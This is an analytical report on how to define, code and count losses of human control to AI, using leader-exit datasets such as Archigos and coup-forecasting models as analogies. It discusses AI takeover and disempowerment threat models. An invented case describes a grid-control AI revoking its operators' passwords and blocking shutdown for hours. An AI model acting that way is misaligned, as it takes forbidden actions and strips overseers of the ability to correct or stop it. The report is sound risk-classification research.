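# Classifying loss of human control to AI when the pathway is gradual, lawful or ambiguous

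## What it means to lose control and to classify the loss

Loss of control to artificial intelligence broadly refers to situations in which people no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. Researchers, legislators and AI companies apply the term to events ranging from a chatbot that bypasses one of its safeguards to human extinction. They also disagree about whether it covers slow, lawful change in which people lose influence without anyone seizing power. This disagreement makes it harder to count such events or estimate their likelihood, because two people can agree on every fact of a case and still classify it differently.

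In the first of two invented cases, a power company runs its grid with an AI system. One night the system revokes its operators' passwords, and for six hours they cannot change its settings or shut it down. Engineers then cut the power to its servers and go back to manual operation.

In another country, parliament starts using AI systems to summarise the ministries' spending requests. Some years later the systems draft the whole budget, and later still they release the money and adjust spending during the year. Members legally vote for each step. After fifteen years no member or official can explain how the budget is decided, and when parliament tries to write one without the systems, it gives up after a month.

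It is unclear whether the two cases belong in the same count. In both, people have come to depend on systems they cannot direct, and the parliament has arguably lost more than the power company. But only the grid failure has a specific time, a breach and an apparent culprit, and the parliament could legally take the work back at any time.

Published classifications disagree on this. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) counts prolonged overdependence on AI systems as a kind of accidental loss of control, which would include the parliament. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and judged only 12 concrete enough to compare. They excluded human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature, so a case like the parliament would probably not be among the 12. A policy practitioner interviewed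 for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date", which seems fair.

The parliament example is some way from present practice, but governments already use AI for related work. According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 13 of 36 member countries reported using AI to support policymaking, and 13 used generative AI to help draft policy documents. The survey covered 2023 and 2024 and had no data for Germany or the United States. Since 2022, South Korea has run its national budgeting and fund management through a system called dBrain+. The OECD's *AI in public financial management* says the system uses AI to analyse fiscal data and detect financial risks.

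### Coding rules and the five questions

A coding rule is a written rule for sorting cases into categories so that different people sort them the same way. Social scientists collect such rules in codebooks. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, compared how four codebooks treat the word "protest". ACLED, a widely used dataset on political violence, requires at least three participants and excludes events at which the protesters are violent. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which covers the United States, sets no minimum and includes violent protests. A report of angry youths smashing shop windows would count as a protest under the Consortium's codebook but not under ACLED's. Halterman and Keith do not call either codebook more accurate, since each serves a different purpose.

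They also distinguish between misapplying a good rule and faithfully applying an incomplete one. More accurate coding corrects only the first error. In Halterman and Keith's simulations, better labelling under an incomplete codebook made estimates less scattered but left them biased. Similarly, if a rule for loss of control does not cover lawful delegation, coders will have to guess how to classify the parliament case, and coding more carefully will not correct their guesses.

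Political scientists have written rules for classifying how national leaders gain and lose office, and datasets such as Archigos rely on them. A usable rule for loss of control to AI has to settle five questions: who held power, what rule if any was broken, who acted, when the loss happened, and whether people can reverse it.

The person who signs a decision may not be the person who makes it, which makes it hard to tell who held power. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) separates the right to decide from the capacity to process information, and uses Chinese administrative history to show how the two can end up in different hands. After the An Lushan rebellion, Tang emperors sent urgent military orders through palace eunuchs to get around a slow civil service. The eunuchs gradually gained authority to forward some reports and delay others, which let them choose which problems reached the throne,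 though the emperor's formal powers stayed the same. By Niu's distinction, the members of the invented parliament still hold the right to decide, but effective power has moved to the systems that prepare what they vote on. A coder who looks at formal office will therefore record no loss, while one who looks for the effective leader, the person who actually exercises power regardless of title, will record a large one.

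The system running the grid clearly broke a rule when it locked out the people authorised to run the grid, but the parliament broke none. A coding rule that requires a breach would therefore exclude the parliament from the start. If the rule doesn't require a breach, the coder needs some other test, because otherwise every ministry that buys accounting software will count as having lost control of its accounts.

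*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* distinguishes adversarial loss, in which an AI system intentionally works to undermine human control, from accidental loss, which has systemic or structural causes. The distinction matters because the proposed response to an accidental loss resembles a circuit breaker, while an adversarial loss calls for escalation. But it is hard to apply, because a rule based on intent requires evidence that investigators may never get. Suppose the grid system's logs show that it revoked the passwords because it had mistaken the operators for intruders. It acted against them, but it is unclear whether it meant to undermine their control. The case would be different again if the actor were a person, such as a finance minister who used the budget systems to get around the parliament.

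A coder can date the grid failure to the minute, but could date the parliament's loss of control to the first vote, the day the systems began to release money, the retirement of the last official able to draft a budget, or the session that failed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes such losses as accumulative, meaning that threats and vulnerabilities build up until a trigger point, at which people lose control. The failed session revealed the parliament's loss but probably did not cause it. The point of no return, after which people can no longer recover control, may have passed years earlier without anyone noticing.

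Reversibility also has more than one meaning. Stix and colleagues rate scenarios by "persistence", which combines how hard it is to prevent further harmful actions by the AI system and how hard it is to interrupt the harm already under way. They compare this to stopping a row of falling dominoes, which is different from standing the fallen ones up again. The grid engineers did both within a night. The parliament can repeal its laws in an afternoon, but it may need years to train people who can write a budget. A coding rule therefore has to specify whether legal power or practical ability decides the matter.

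### What control is

All five questions presuppose some idea of control, but much of the literature lacks one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism and proposes that someone is in control if they can set goals that are plausibly within reach but would not come about anyway, and can then reliably achieve them. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and a person who wins a fair lottery did not control the draw, because they could not win reliably.

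Control depends on four conditions. Whoever is in control must be able to set and change goals. They must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Their means must be sufficient for the disturbances that arise, a requirement known in cybernetics (the study of regulation and feedback) as requisite variety. The parts of an organisation must also pursue goals that fit those of the whole. If any of these conditions fails, some control is lost. The grid operators knew what they wanted but could no longer intervene. In the parliament, more than one condition is failing, because members see only what the systems show them and lack the capacity to do the work another way.

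Chin and colleagues' definition does not require people to control AI systems directly. If the parliament can still decide that it wants more spent on hospitals and less on roads, and reliably gets that, it remains in control of its budget, even if its members understand little about how the systems work. If it can no longer form such aims for itself, or forms them and gets something else, it has lost control, even if the accounts balance. The facts given so far do not show which of these is true, so a coder would have to find out.

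Some writers doubt that humans have any control to lose. Chin and colleagues discuss the view that nobody can command a political system from outside, only disturb it. Their reply, which seems right, is that the disagreement is partly about framing. A government that steers imperfectly is still in a different position from one that cannot steer at all, and people need a word for the difference.

A more serious difficulty for counting cases is that the definition leaves the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to context. It is also very broad. A driver who skids on a wet road has lost control by its standard, perhaps for two seconds, and Chin and colleagues accept that people have long been losing control in this sense. The definition is clearer than most, but using it to code cases would still require thresholds for how reliable control must be, for how long, and over what.

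### Control of a system and control of society's direction

Control in this sense is always relative to who has it and at what level. Chin and colleagues use this point to distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing the ability to shape the world in desired ways. Writers on AI often conflate the two, and many assume that the first leads to the second without always explaining how.

Losing control of an AI system and losing control of a country's direction can each happen without the other. The power company lost control of its AI system for six hours, but the country's direction did not change. The parliament's systems may follow every instruction and switch off on request while the country's spending moves away from anything its citizens chose. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining power, as when courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence lose some of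 their capacity to reach sound judgments.

Loss of control can be sudden or gradual, whether it involves an AI system or a whole society. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) separates an AI developer's loss of control from society's, on the ground that mixing them makes an analysis too diffuse to be useful. A developer can lose control over its own infrastructure and code, and the conditions for this can build up without any single dramatic failure, as AI systems gain the ability to change code, influence training and take part in monitoring.

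When humanity as a whole loses control, it is hard to say who held power before. Chin and colleagues point out that humanity has no central authority and no explicit list of goals. Its loss of control may consist of countless local decisions to delegate to AI, many of them sensible at the time.

### Three forms of disempowerment

Disempowerment is people's loss of the power to shape their own future, whether or not anyone took it from them. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three forms. The first is domination, which is illegitimate power over people, enough to get them to do what they otherwise would not. An AI system that forced people to work for its own ends would dominate them. A basketball coach also tells players what to do, but with their consent and for their good, so the coach's power does not disempower them.

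Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent daily life. AI systems might cause it without giving anyone orders, by using so many resources that people could no longer get food and shelter. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. In Bales's example, people keep most of Earth's resources and live well there, while AI systems run a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. He leaves somewhat open whether this case should be called disempowerment, since the people in it may be flourishing.

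The forms differ in what they imply about who acted. Domination always has a dominator, because having power over someone means that person is subject to it. But one party can gain the capacity to do things without anyone else losing it, and Bales notes that many systems with modest goals might together incapacitate or disenfranchise people even though none of them aimed to.

His argument concerns AI systems that actively seize power. He sets aside cases where groups of people use AI to seize power for themselves, and cases where AI has made the world too complex for people to understand and shape. The parliament is closest to the second kind of case, so his argument does not cover it. His term "disenfranchisement" still applies, because the country's citizens are well on the way to a local form of it.

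### Seizure, erosion and handover

Bales's terms describe what people lose, and this report uses three working names for how they lose it. In a seizure, AI systems or people using them take power against the rules. In an erosion, human influence shrinks through many small steps, none of which has to break a rule. In a handover, people knowingly transfer decisions to AI systems.

Real cases can combine seizure, handover and erosion. The grid failure looks like a small seizure. The parliament case began as a handover, because members knew what they were voting for, and continued as erosion, because nobody voted to lose the skill of writing a budget. Niu describes the same mixture, in which formal authority stays where it was and people often submit voluntarily, in the name of efficiency. Even the argument that AI will take over outright tends to include a handover. One of the claims Bales lists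 as important to that argument is that humans will voluntarily hand substantial power to goal-driven systems, which would then be well placed to take the rest.

When a loss of control involves several pathways in sequence, a coder can record all of them, only the first, or only the one under way at the point of no return. A takeover that began with lawful delegation and ended with the AI seizing control would be classified as a handover if coded by its first step, but as a seizure if coded by its last.

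### Base rates

These choices affect forecasts because many forecasts start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened per unit of exposure. Suppose researchers follow 50 countries for 20 years, or 1,000 country-years, and armed groups drive 10 leaders from office in that time. The base rate is 1 percent per country per year. If the coding rule also includes 20 leaders who kept their titles but lost effective power, the same history gives a base rate of 3 percent.

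The unit of exposure is also unsettled for AI. The natural unit is a year of one system's operation for the grid failure and a year of one country's government for the parliament. The two events can be counted together, but there is no obvious number to divide the count by to get a rate.

The events themselves may also go unrecorded. Niu compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with greater state capacity and more digital administration had fewer publicly visible AI failures, after controlling for the growth of their AI sectors. He considers this consistent with governments handling failures internally before the public sees them. The correlation could also arise because capable governments have fewer failures, but if he is even partly right, a base rate drawn from public incident records will be too low where AI is most deeply built into administration.

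## How political scientists code the way leaders lose power

The fall of a national leader is easier to see than most losses of control, because countries have few leaders and newspapers follow them closely. Political scientists still needed a long rulebook to count such falls consistently. Archigos is one standard dataset of leaders. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, 2009) presents a version covering 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. The dataset records when and how each leader gained and lost power, and whether they went into exile, went to prison or died within a year of losing it.

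Each row covers one spell in office, so a leader who loses power and later returns has two rows. The return does not change how the first exit is coded.

The 2009 version had 3,025 spells. Version 4.1, available on the University of Rochester's *Archigos* home page, runs to the end of 2015. It has 3,409 rows, according to RDocumentation's *archigos* page, a guide for users of the statistics software R.

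The rules are short, but Goemans and colleagues also publish a file of case descriptions that explains and gives sources for their potentially controversial codes. The file ran to about 500 pages in 2009 and almost 900 by version 4.1. Users who disagree with a code can see why the coders chose it and change it, which is arguably more useful than refining the definitions further.

### The effective leader

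Archigos assigns each country one effective leader at a time, regardless of title, whereas some earlier datasets listed two or more. Coders generally choose the prime minister in a parliamentary system, the president in a presidential one, and the party chairman in a communist state. In Finland, France and Portugal, which mix the parliamentary and presidential systems, they choose the president because presidents in such systems typically control foreign policy. A French president therefore remains the leader even while a prime minister from a rival party runs domestic affairs, so the rule probably suits a study of war better than a study of welfare spending.

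Coders disregard titles when someone without the title clearly held power. Rafael Trujillo, the dictator of the Dominican Republic, did not hold the presidency between 16 August 1938 and 18 May 1942, but he continued to rule from behind the scenes. A dataset based on titles would show him leaving in 1938 and returning in 1942, while Goemans and colleagues treat him as the ruler throughout. This rule becomes less reliable as the real ruler's role becomes harder to detect.

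### Four ways of losing office

Under the Archigos rules, a leader can lose office in four ways. A regular exit follows the country's rules, conventions and norms, as with voluntary retirement, a term limit or defeat in an election. An exit is irregular when someone removes the leader in violation of explicit rules and established conventions. Most irregular exits involve force or the threat of it, and domestic opponents are usually responsible. The third category, removal by another state, covers only direct intervention, such as a successful invasion. The last is natural death, which includes illness and, despite its name, suicide.

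Read strictly, these definitions don't cover a removal that obeys the constitution but breaks a long-standing convention. Such a removal is not fully regular, but it also doesn't contravene both explicit rules and conventions, so the coders have to settle these cases one by one.

Goemans and colleagues reported the following exits, with suicides and retirements through ill health on separate lines.

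| Manner of exit | Leader spells | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1,955 | 64.6% |
| Irregular | 577 | 19.1% |
| Death by natural causes | 184 | 6.1% |
| Still in office when the data ended | 169 | 5.6% |
| Deposed by another state | 72 | 2.4% |
| Retired through ill health | 60 | 2.0% |
| Suicide | 5 | 0.2% |
| Unknown | 3 | 0.1% |
| Total | 3,025 | 100% |

The 19 percent is a share of spells and does not directly measure the risk in any one year. The average spell lasted 1,523 days, a little over four years, which implies roughly 12,600 years of rule in total and between four and five irregular exits for every 100 of those years. The median spell was only 729 days. About one leader in twenty lasted less than three weeks, and another one in twenty stayed for more than 16 years. A three-week spell counts as much as a thirty-year one, so a few turbulent countries can account for a large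 part of the irregular exits.

For removals after 1918, the dataset also records who removed the leader. This breakdown covers 501 leaders, including those deposed by foreign states. It omits 148 earlier removals that the coders had not yet classified in this detail.

| Who or what removed the leader | Removals | With foreign support |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic military | 260 | 4 |
| Domestic rebels | 54 | 11 |
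| Threat or use of force by another state | 45 | not applicable |
| Other government actors | 42 | 3 |
| Internal power struggle, mainly within a military regime | 32 | not recorded |
| Popular protest | 31 | 3 |
| Assassination by an unsupported individual | 24 | not applicable |
| Other | 13 | not recorded |

Soldiers account for just over half of these removals. The published breakdown also has a row of 2,376 spells for leaders who lost power in a "regular manner", but the main table lists only 1,955 regular exits. The difference equals the number of leaders who died naturally, retired because of ill health, killed themselves, left in unknown circumstances or were still in office. The row therefore overstates the number of lawful departures, and 169 of the leaders it includes had not left office.

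### Rules for hard cases

When army officers oust a president and the vice-president takes over as the constitution provides, coders record an irregular exit for the president and a regular entry for the vice-president. They do the same if the legislature instead appoints an interim leader under the country's procedures. A dataset that recorded only entries would miss the irregular exit in both cases.

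Goemans and colleagues classify a removal as foreign based on who carried it out, regardless of who planned it. Domestic forces overthrew Salvador Allende of Chile and Mohammad Mossadegh of Iran in coups that many people attribute to foreign governments, so both are coded as irregular exits rather than foreign removals. Similarly, when coding how leaders come to power, they do not count a foreign state's backing for a candidate as imposing a leader. The finer codes do record foreign support for domestic actors, but in only 21 removals after 1918. That is probably an undercount, since covert help tends to leave few records.

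Coders treat every assassination as an irregular exit, without judging whether the killer had a political motive. This has the drawback of putting a deranged gunman in the same category as a military junta. But coders would otherwise have to guess at private intentions, and different coders would guess differently. Under a similar rule, a coder could classify the power company's lockout without settling what its AI system intended.

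### What happens to leaders afterwards

A distinction that coders apply consistently may still be uninformative. Goemans and colleagues compared their distinction between regular and irregular exits with what happened to leaders in the year after they lost power. They recorded the most severe punishment each leader suffered, counting refuge in an embassy as exile and house arrest as imprisonment. Of the 1,893 regular leavers whose fate they could code, 93 percent went unpunished, compared with 19 percent of 567 irregular leavers. Of the irregular leavers, 43 percent went into exile, 18 percent went to prison and 20 percent lost their lives.

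Part of this contrast follows from how irregular exits are defined. Assassinations count as irregular exits, and many assassinated leaders must also be counted as deaths in these figures, because the comparison leaves out only 10 of the 577 irregular exits and lone assassins killed 24 leaders after 1918. But dropping every death from the irregular group would raise the unpunished share only to about 24 percent.

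The punishment may also not be entirely separate from the removal. People who overthrow a leader often decide what to do with him, and they may remove him by forcing him into exile. So the figures don't establish that breaking the rules leads to punishment, but they do show that how a leader lost power is informative in ways the date alone is not. How he gained power is informative too, since leaders who came to power irregularly were over three times more likely to lose it irregularly.

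What leaders expect to happen to them after losing office may affect what they do while still in power. Wim Kok, a Dutch prime minister, resigned after parliament discussed Dutch responsibility in the Srebrenica massacre, and went on to well-paid seats on company boards. A ruler who expects prison or death has more reason than a leader like Kok to gamble on a war. Goemans and colleagues suggest that studies have found only weak evidence of such gambling partly because they treated loss of office as the worst that could happen to a leader.

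### Each country's own rules

Coders judge an exit by the rules of the country where it happens, so the same act can be regular in one country and irregular in another. Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, give the example of a father who hands power to his son. This is a regular succession in a monarchy, but it could well be irregular in a democracy that is supposed to elect its leaders. Coding an exit as irregular therefore does not mean it was undemocratic or unjust, and an exit that follows appalling rules can still be coded as regular.

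The coder still has to decide what the rules were and whether people followed them. President Eyadéma of Togo died in February 2005, and the army installed his son Faure Gnassingbé before the president of the National Assembly, who was next in line, could return to the country. A list of coups that Beger and colleagues consulted includes the case, but Archigos does not list the son's entry into office as irregular. Beger and colleagues mention that he later won elections. Those elections may have influenced the code, but they shouldn't have, because they don't show whether the army followed the rules in February.

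Resignations under pressure are even harder to code. As protests grew in East Germany in 1989, members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, planned to remove the country's leader, Erich Honecker. Honecker followed the committee's tradition of unanimity and voted for his own dismissal. Officially, he left because of poor health. Slobodan Milosevic of Yugoslavia resigned in 2000 after the electoral committee, probably because of mass protests, reconsidered its earlier ruling and found that his rival had won. *Going, going, gone?* (Gleditsch, Olar and Radean, 2022) reports that neither exit is irregular by the Archigos criteria. Gleditsch helped create Archigos, so this reading carries some weight.

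Beger and colleagues read the criteria differently. They updated the data themselves from 2012 on, and coded the 2012 resignation of Romania's prime minister, Emil Boc, as irregular because he resigned under pressure from protests. They count a democratic leader's exit as irregular if the leader resigns unwillingly in the face of mass protests, without losing an election or reaching a term limit. Milosevic had lost an election, so his case fits either reading. But it is hard to see how Boc's exit broke Romania's rules if Honecker's did not break East Germany's.

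People who want to remove a leader also have reason to make the exit look regular. The officers who took power in Zimbabwe in 2017 insisted they were not staging a coup. They offered President Robert Mugabe a safe retirement if he resigned and threatened him with impeachment if he refused. In Algeria in 2019, after weeks of protest against President Abdelaziz Bouteflika, the military called for invoking a constitutional article on presidents too ill to govern. He resigned the next day.

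Gleditsch and colleagues compare searching for the ultimate cause of such exits to classifying underlying causes of death, on which agreement is notoriously low. In their own study of protest, they avoid the problem by counting every exit, voluntary or forced. This loses information about rule-breaking, but coders are much more likely to agree on whether a leader left than on why.

The ambiguity may also affect the historical trend. Irregular exits fell from about a third of all exits in the 1970s to a low of less than a tenth after the 1990s. Gleditsch and colleagues attribute this partly to a decline in military coup attempts, possibly because plotters now expect sanctions. If the threat of sanctions also leads officers to arrange resignations instead of announcing coups, some of the decline reflects forced exits being recorded as resignations.

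### New leaders and new regimes

A regime can survive the loss of its leader. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) defines a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. When Islamic extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, an officer from his inner circle, quickly replaced him and the same group went on ruling. The regime did end in Tunisia, which moved toward democracy after Zine Ben Ali fled in 2011, and in Iran, where protests drove out the Shah in 1979 and Muslim clerics established a new autocracy.

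Since the Second World War, only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies have ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter have produced a democracy. Geddes and colleagues calculate that treating leader changes in the Archigos dataset as regime changes understates the stability of autocracies by about 50 percent, while counting only transitions to democracy overstates how long autocratic regimes survive by 100 percent.

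The choice of what to measure can determine a study's conclusion. In *Democracy and Development*, Adam Przeworski and coauthors concluded that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. But they measured unbroken periods of autocracy, during which one dictatorship may replace another. Geddes and colleagues point out that the result therefore shows only that crises do not make democratisation more likely.

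Goemans and colleagues recognized that a new leader does not always mean a new regime. For example, they saw no change of regime when François Duvalier of Haiti passed power to his son. To identify changes in the ruling coalition, they looked for an irregular exit followed within twelve months by an irregular entry. This rule excludes cases in which a designated vice-president lawfully takes over from an ousted leader.

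The Archigos rule picked out 245 country-years, while Polity, a dataset that scores how democratic countries are, showed a country crossing the threshold of democracy in 190. Only 15 appeared in both. Iran's revolution is one reason for the small overlap, since its Polity score moved only from −10 to −6 and the country counted as undemocratic before and after. The Archigos rule is still only a proxy, because a general who ousts another member of the same junta could satisfy it without changing the regime.

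### How newer datasets code exits

Newer datasets mostly subdivide the Archigos categories and keep its distinction between regular and irregular exits. Subdividing was most useful for the regular category, which holds nearly two-thirds of all spells in office and groups a president who reaches a term limit with a prime minister who resigns in disgrace. *Introducing Regular Turnover Details, 1960–2015* (Licht 2022) separates lawful exits that suggest political failure from those that do not, and its dataset also records whether the successor was an heir or a challenger. Without this information, a researcher might credit foreign pressure with removing a leader whose term had run out and whose chosen heir took over.

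The Leader Survival Data go back to 1789. In the dataset's *Codebook*, Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) reproduce the Archigos instructions for coding exits, including the rulings on Allende, Mossadegh and assassinations. They add subtypes, such as voluntary retirement and death in battle, and let coders mark an exit as highly uncertain. This small addition is useful because coders could give Mugabe's resignation the same code as an ordinary retirement but mark it as uncertain.

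They differ more from Archigos in how they code changes of office. When a leader moves to a different type of office, the coders start a new row and record an exit from the old one, even if the person never lost power. The codebook has a special code for such moves, but according to a note below it, coders should use the general code for other regular exits instead. The numeric codes for individual leaders are also unfinished. A researcher who counted exits without first matching names could therefore mistake a change of office for a loss of power.

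### Leaders who stay

A leader who cancels an election or ignores a term limit and stays in office has no exit to code. Exit data therefore miss self-coups, in which someone already in office unlawfully extends their power. Zhu, in a thesis on coups and self-coups, counted 83 self-coup attempts between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 succeeded. If a leader who stayed on this way retires voluntarily twenty years later, the exit is coded as regular, and the code does not record the unlawful years before it.

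A leader can also lose power while keeping the title. Archigos can record this when another person takes over, because coders can name the new effective leader and date the change. The newer codebook also allows for several leaders at once, or for a collective body such as a junta. Neither scheme has a category for power that moves to a procedure or a machine. In the invented parliament that gradually handed its budget to AI systems, prime ministers could have been replaced by election throughout the fifteen years, and coders would classify every exit as regular.

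## How the coding rule changes the count and the forecast

The number of times leaders gain or lose office irregularly can more than double depending on which events a researcher counts. Beger and colleagues tried to forecast irregular leadership changes, in which a leader enters office irregularly, leaves it irregularly, or both. They used monthly data on up to 168 countries from March 2001 to March 2014.

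It contains 45 such changes. The old leader left irregularly in 43 of them, the new leader came in irregularly in 21, and both happened in 19. In most of the 24 cases where only the exit was irregular, protesters or rebels drove out the leader, and the successor then took office through the line of succession or an election.

Beger and colleagues also checked their events against the list of coups in Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). The list has 17 successful coups in the same period, 16 of which are irregular leadership changes. It also has 16 failed coups, none of which is an irregular change, because the leader stayed in power.

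The study's list of individual events appears to have its entry and exit headings swapped. For example, it shows President Conté of Guinea leaving irregularly, although he died in office and soldiers then seized power. The cross-tabulations agree with the text, so they are safer to use.

### From counts to base rates

The cross-tabulations cover 26,716 country-months, slightly more than 168 countries could supply in 157 months, but the difference is too small to matter here. Dividing by 12 gives about 2,226 country-years. The base rate for any irregular change is 45 ÷ 2,226, or about 2.0 percent per country per year. Narrower rules applied to the same history give lower rates.

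| What counts as an event | Events | Rate per country per year |
|---|---|---|
| Any irregular leadership change | 45 | 2.02% |
| Irregular exit | 43 | 1.93% |
| Coup attempt, successful or not | 33 | 1.48% |
| Irregular entry | 21 | 0.94% |
| Irregular exit and irregular entry together | 19 | 0.85% |
| Successful coup | 17 | 0.76% |

Over ten years, a country with average risk would have about an 18 percent chance of at least one irregular change of leader but only a 7 percent chance of a successful coup. A newspaper could reasonably call either figure the risk of an unlawful change of leader.

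The coding rule affects the estimated rate more than sampling error does here. If the events are independent, the 95 percent interval is about 0.4 to 1.2 percent a year for successful coups and about 1.5 to 2.7 percent for all irregular changes. The period also matters, since the Archigos figures for 1875 to 2004 imply between four and five irregular exits per 100 years of rule, more than twice the rate in these 13 years.

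### Three borderline cases

Beger and colleagues code Emil Boc's resignation as prime minister of Romania as an irregular exit. His government had adopted austerity measures in 2009 to obtain a loan from the International Monetary Fund. He resigned after protests broke out in early 2012, following changes to health care law and the dismissal of a critical health minister. Under the same coding rules, a prime minister who loses the confidence of parliament leaves regularly. Boc had lost a confidence vote in October 2009 and was later reinstated. If he had left for good after that vote, his exit would have been coded as regular, though he would have been no more willing to go.

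The 45 events also involve Latvian, Greek and Bulgarian prime ministers, so nearly a tenth of the irregular changes took place in European Union member states. Many readers would probably not expect these cases in a dataset that includes the fall of Muammar Gaddafi.

Togo's succession in 2005, when the army installed the dead president's son, is the only successful coup not counted as an irregular change. Soldiers also took power in Guinea in 2008 after a president died, but Archigos codes that entry as irregular. Beger and colleagues call the two cases similar. Togo also fits the coup definition poorly, because Powell and Thyne require an attempt to unseat the sitting executive, and the president was already dead. Calling it a coup makes sense only if the target was his lawful successor, who had not yet taken office.

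Thailand's Constitutional Court removed Prime Minister Yingluck Shinawatra on 7 May 2014 after ruling that she had abused her power. Beger and colleagues, who were then finishing their forecasts, wrote that this would be another irregular leadership change, but they did not say which rule or convention the court had broken. Removal by a court with the authority to do it looks regular. To code it as irregular, a coder would have to decide that the ruling was a pretext, which requires the kind of judgement about motives that the Archigos coding rules don't require for assassinations. The army seized power later that month, so Thailand had an irregular change within the forecast period however the court's ruling is coded.

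Such cases have little effect on the overall rate, but they can change the forecast for an individual country much more. Leaving out the four European Union cases lowers the overall rate from 2.0 to 1.8 percent, and adding Togo raises it to 2.1 percent.

### Whether a country is at risk, and when

Beger and colleagues used a split-population model, which estimates separately whether a country is at risk and when an event will occur. Ordinary duration models assume that every country will eventually have the event. This is a poor assumption for coups, since Sweden is very unlikely to have one in any period a forecaster cares about. Including such countries makes the risk look too low in vulnerable ones.

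The model divides each country's history into spells, which run from one irregular change to the next. Let π be the probability that a country is immune, f(t) the probability density of an event at time t in a country at risk, and S(t) the probability that a country at risk reaches time t without one. A spell that ended in an event contributes (1 − π)f(t) to the likelihood. A spell with no event so far contributes π + (1 − π)S(t), because the country may be immune, or it may be at risk and not have had an event yet.

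The forecast for a given month is the probability that the country is at risk multiplied by the hazard, which is the chance of an event in an at-risk country that has had none so far. If the hazard is 1 percent, a country that is 90 percent likely to be at risk has a forecast of 0.9 percent, and one that is 1 percent likely to be at risk has a forecast of 0.01 percent. Facts that change slowly, such as income per person, determine the probability of being at risk, while facts that change faster, such as monthly counts of protests in news reports, determine the timing.

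Coding decisions enter the model directly. Researchers code a spell as at risk if it ended in an irregular change, and as not at risk if no such change had happened by the end of the data. Before Boc resigned, Romania had gone about 22 years without an irregular change. Coding his resignation as irregular puts those years in the at-risk group and restarts the count of years since the last irregular change. If coders had called it regular, the same years would have gone in the not-at-risk group.

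For April to September 2014, the model gave Romania a 3 percent chance of an irregular change, the same as Afghanistan. The base rate implies about 1 percent for an average country over six months. Boc's resignation probably accounts for some of the difference, but the study does not show how much.

The same convention does not work for an event that has never happened, such as a worldwide loss of control to AI. Every spell would count as not at risk, leaving no examples from which to estimate what makes a case vulnerable. A forecaster would have to use the rate for some other kind of event, along with the coding rule behind that rate.

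The highest forecasts were 28 percent for Ukraine, 19 percent for Bosnia and Herzegovina and 10 percent for Yemen. The model predicted roughly a quarter of the irregular changes, and about half of its warnings fell within six months of one. These figures are more informative than its accuracy, which was about 98 percent when Beger and colleagues combined the monthly predictions into yearly ones. Predicting no irregular change anywhere would be about as accurate, because so few country-years contain one.

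### Mixing coups with protests

Classic military coups make up 35 percent of the irregular changes, and mass protests account for 38 percent of the irregular exits. Most of the rest are armed revolts or coups by people outside the military. Beger and colleagues accept that these have different causes, but argue that they share an outcome worth forecasting. Pooling them seems reasonable for a government that mainly wants to know whether a foreign leader will still be in office in six months. It also gives the model more cases to learn from, since there were only 17 successful coups.

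However, a pooled model can hide what drives each kind of event. For example, a ruler may build up a rival security force to protect himself from his generals. Beger and colleagues cite research on the Arab Spring which found that armies sidelined in this way were unwilling to put down protests. The same policy could therefore make a coup less likely and a successful uprising more likely, so it might appear to have no effect in a pooled model.

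Coups and uprisings are also competing risks, meaning whichever happens first prevents the other from being observed. If protesters drive out a president in March, nobody will learn whether the army would have removed him in June.

To account for the variety of causes, Beger and colleagues built seven models around themes such as protest, finance and internal conflict, and took a weighted average of their forecasts. The models for internal conflict and for contagion from neighbouring countries together received 97 percent of the weight. Averaging only partly addresses the variety of causes, because all seven models predict the same pooled event.

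Other research suggests that finer categories can reveal differences that are hidden when cases are pooled. In *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, Sudduth and Bell (2018) studied leaders of non-democratic countries who had come to power irregularly. Those who overthrew the whole regime by force were three to five times less likely to be forced out than those who rose through an irregular reshuffle within it. Sudduth and Bell argue that a leader who has just defeated a regime has shown rivals how strong his supporters are, though this advantage fades with time. In *Varieties of Coups D'état*, Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) introduced the Colpus dataset, which similarly separates coups that replace a regime from coups that only reshuffle its leaders, and poverty predicts only the first kind.

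### What counts as a coup

Counting only coups does not remove the problem, because researchers define coups differently. Powell and Thyne count only illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive. They exclude plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression. They also exclude legal pressure, such as a Thai general publicly advising the prime minister to step down during mass protests in 2008.

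They built their list by merging 14 earlier datasets, which gave 1,259 distinct alleged coups. About 810, nearly two-thirds, failed their test. Some failed for lack of evidence or a precise date, but about two-thirds of the rejected events did not meet the definition. These included 167 cases with no open attempt to seize power, 153 cases of rebel fighting and 52 self-coups. Most of the disagreement between datasets was therefore about coding rules, and better archives would not have resolved it.

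Powell and Thyne also measured how closely each earlier dataset matched their own rule. Agreement ranged from 67.7 to 88.3 percent. These scores are somewhat inflated because they also count as agreement the events that a dataset left out and Powell and Thyne reject. Of the events each dataset included, Powell and Thyne rejected between 16 and 49 percent. Neither figure measures how often two coders using the same rule would agree.

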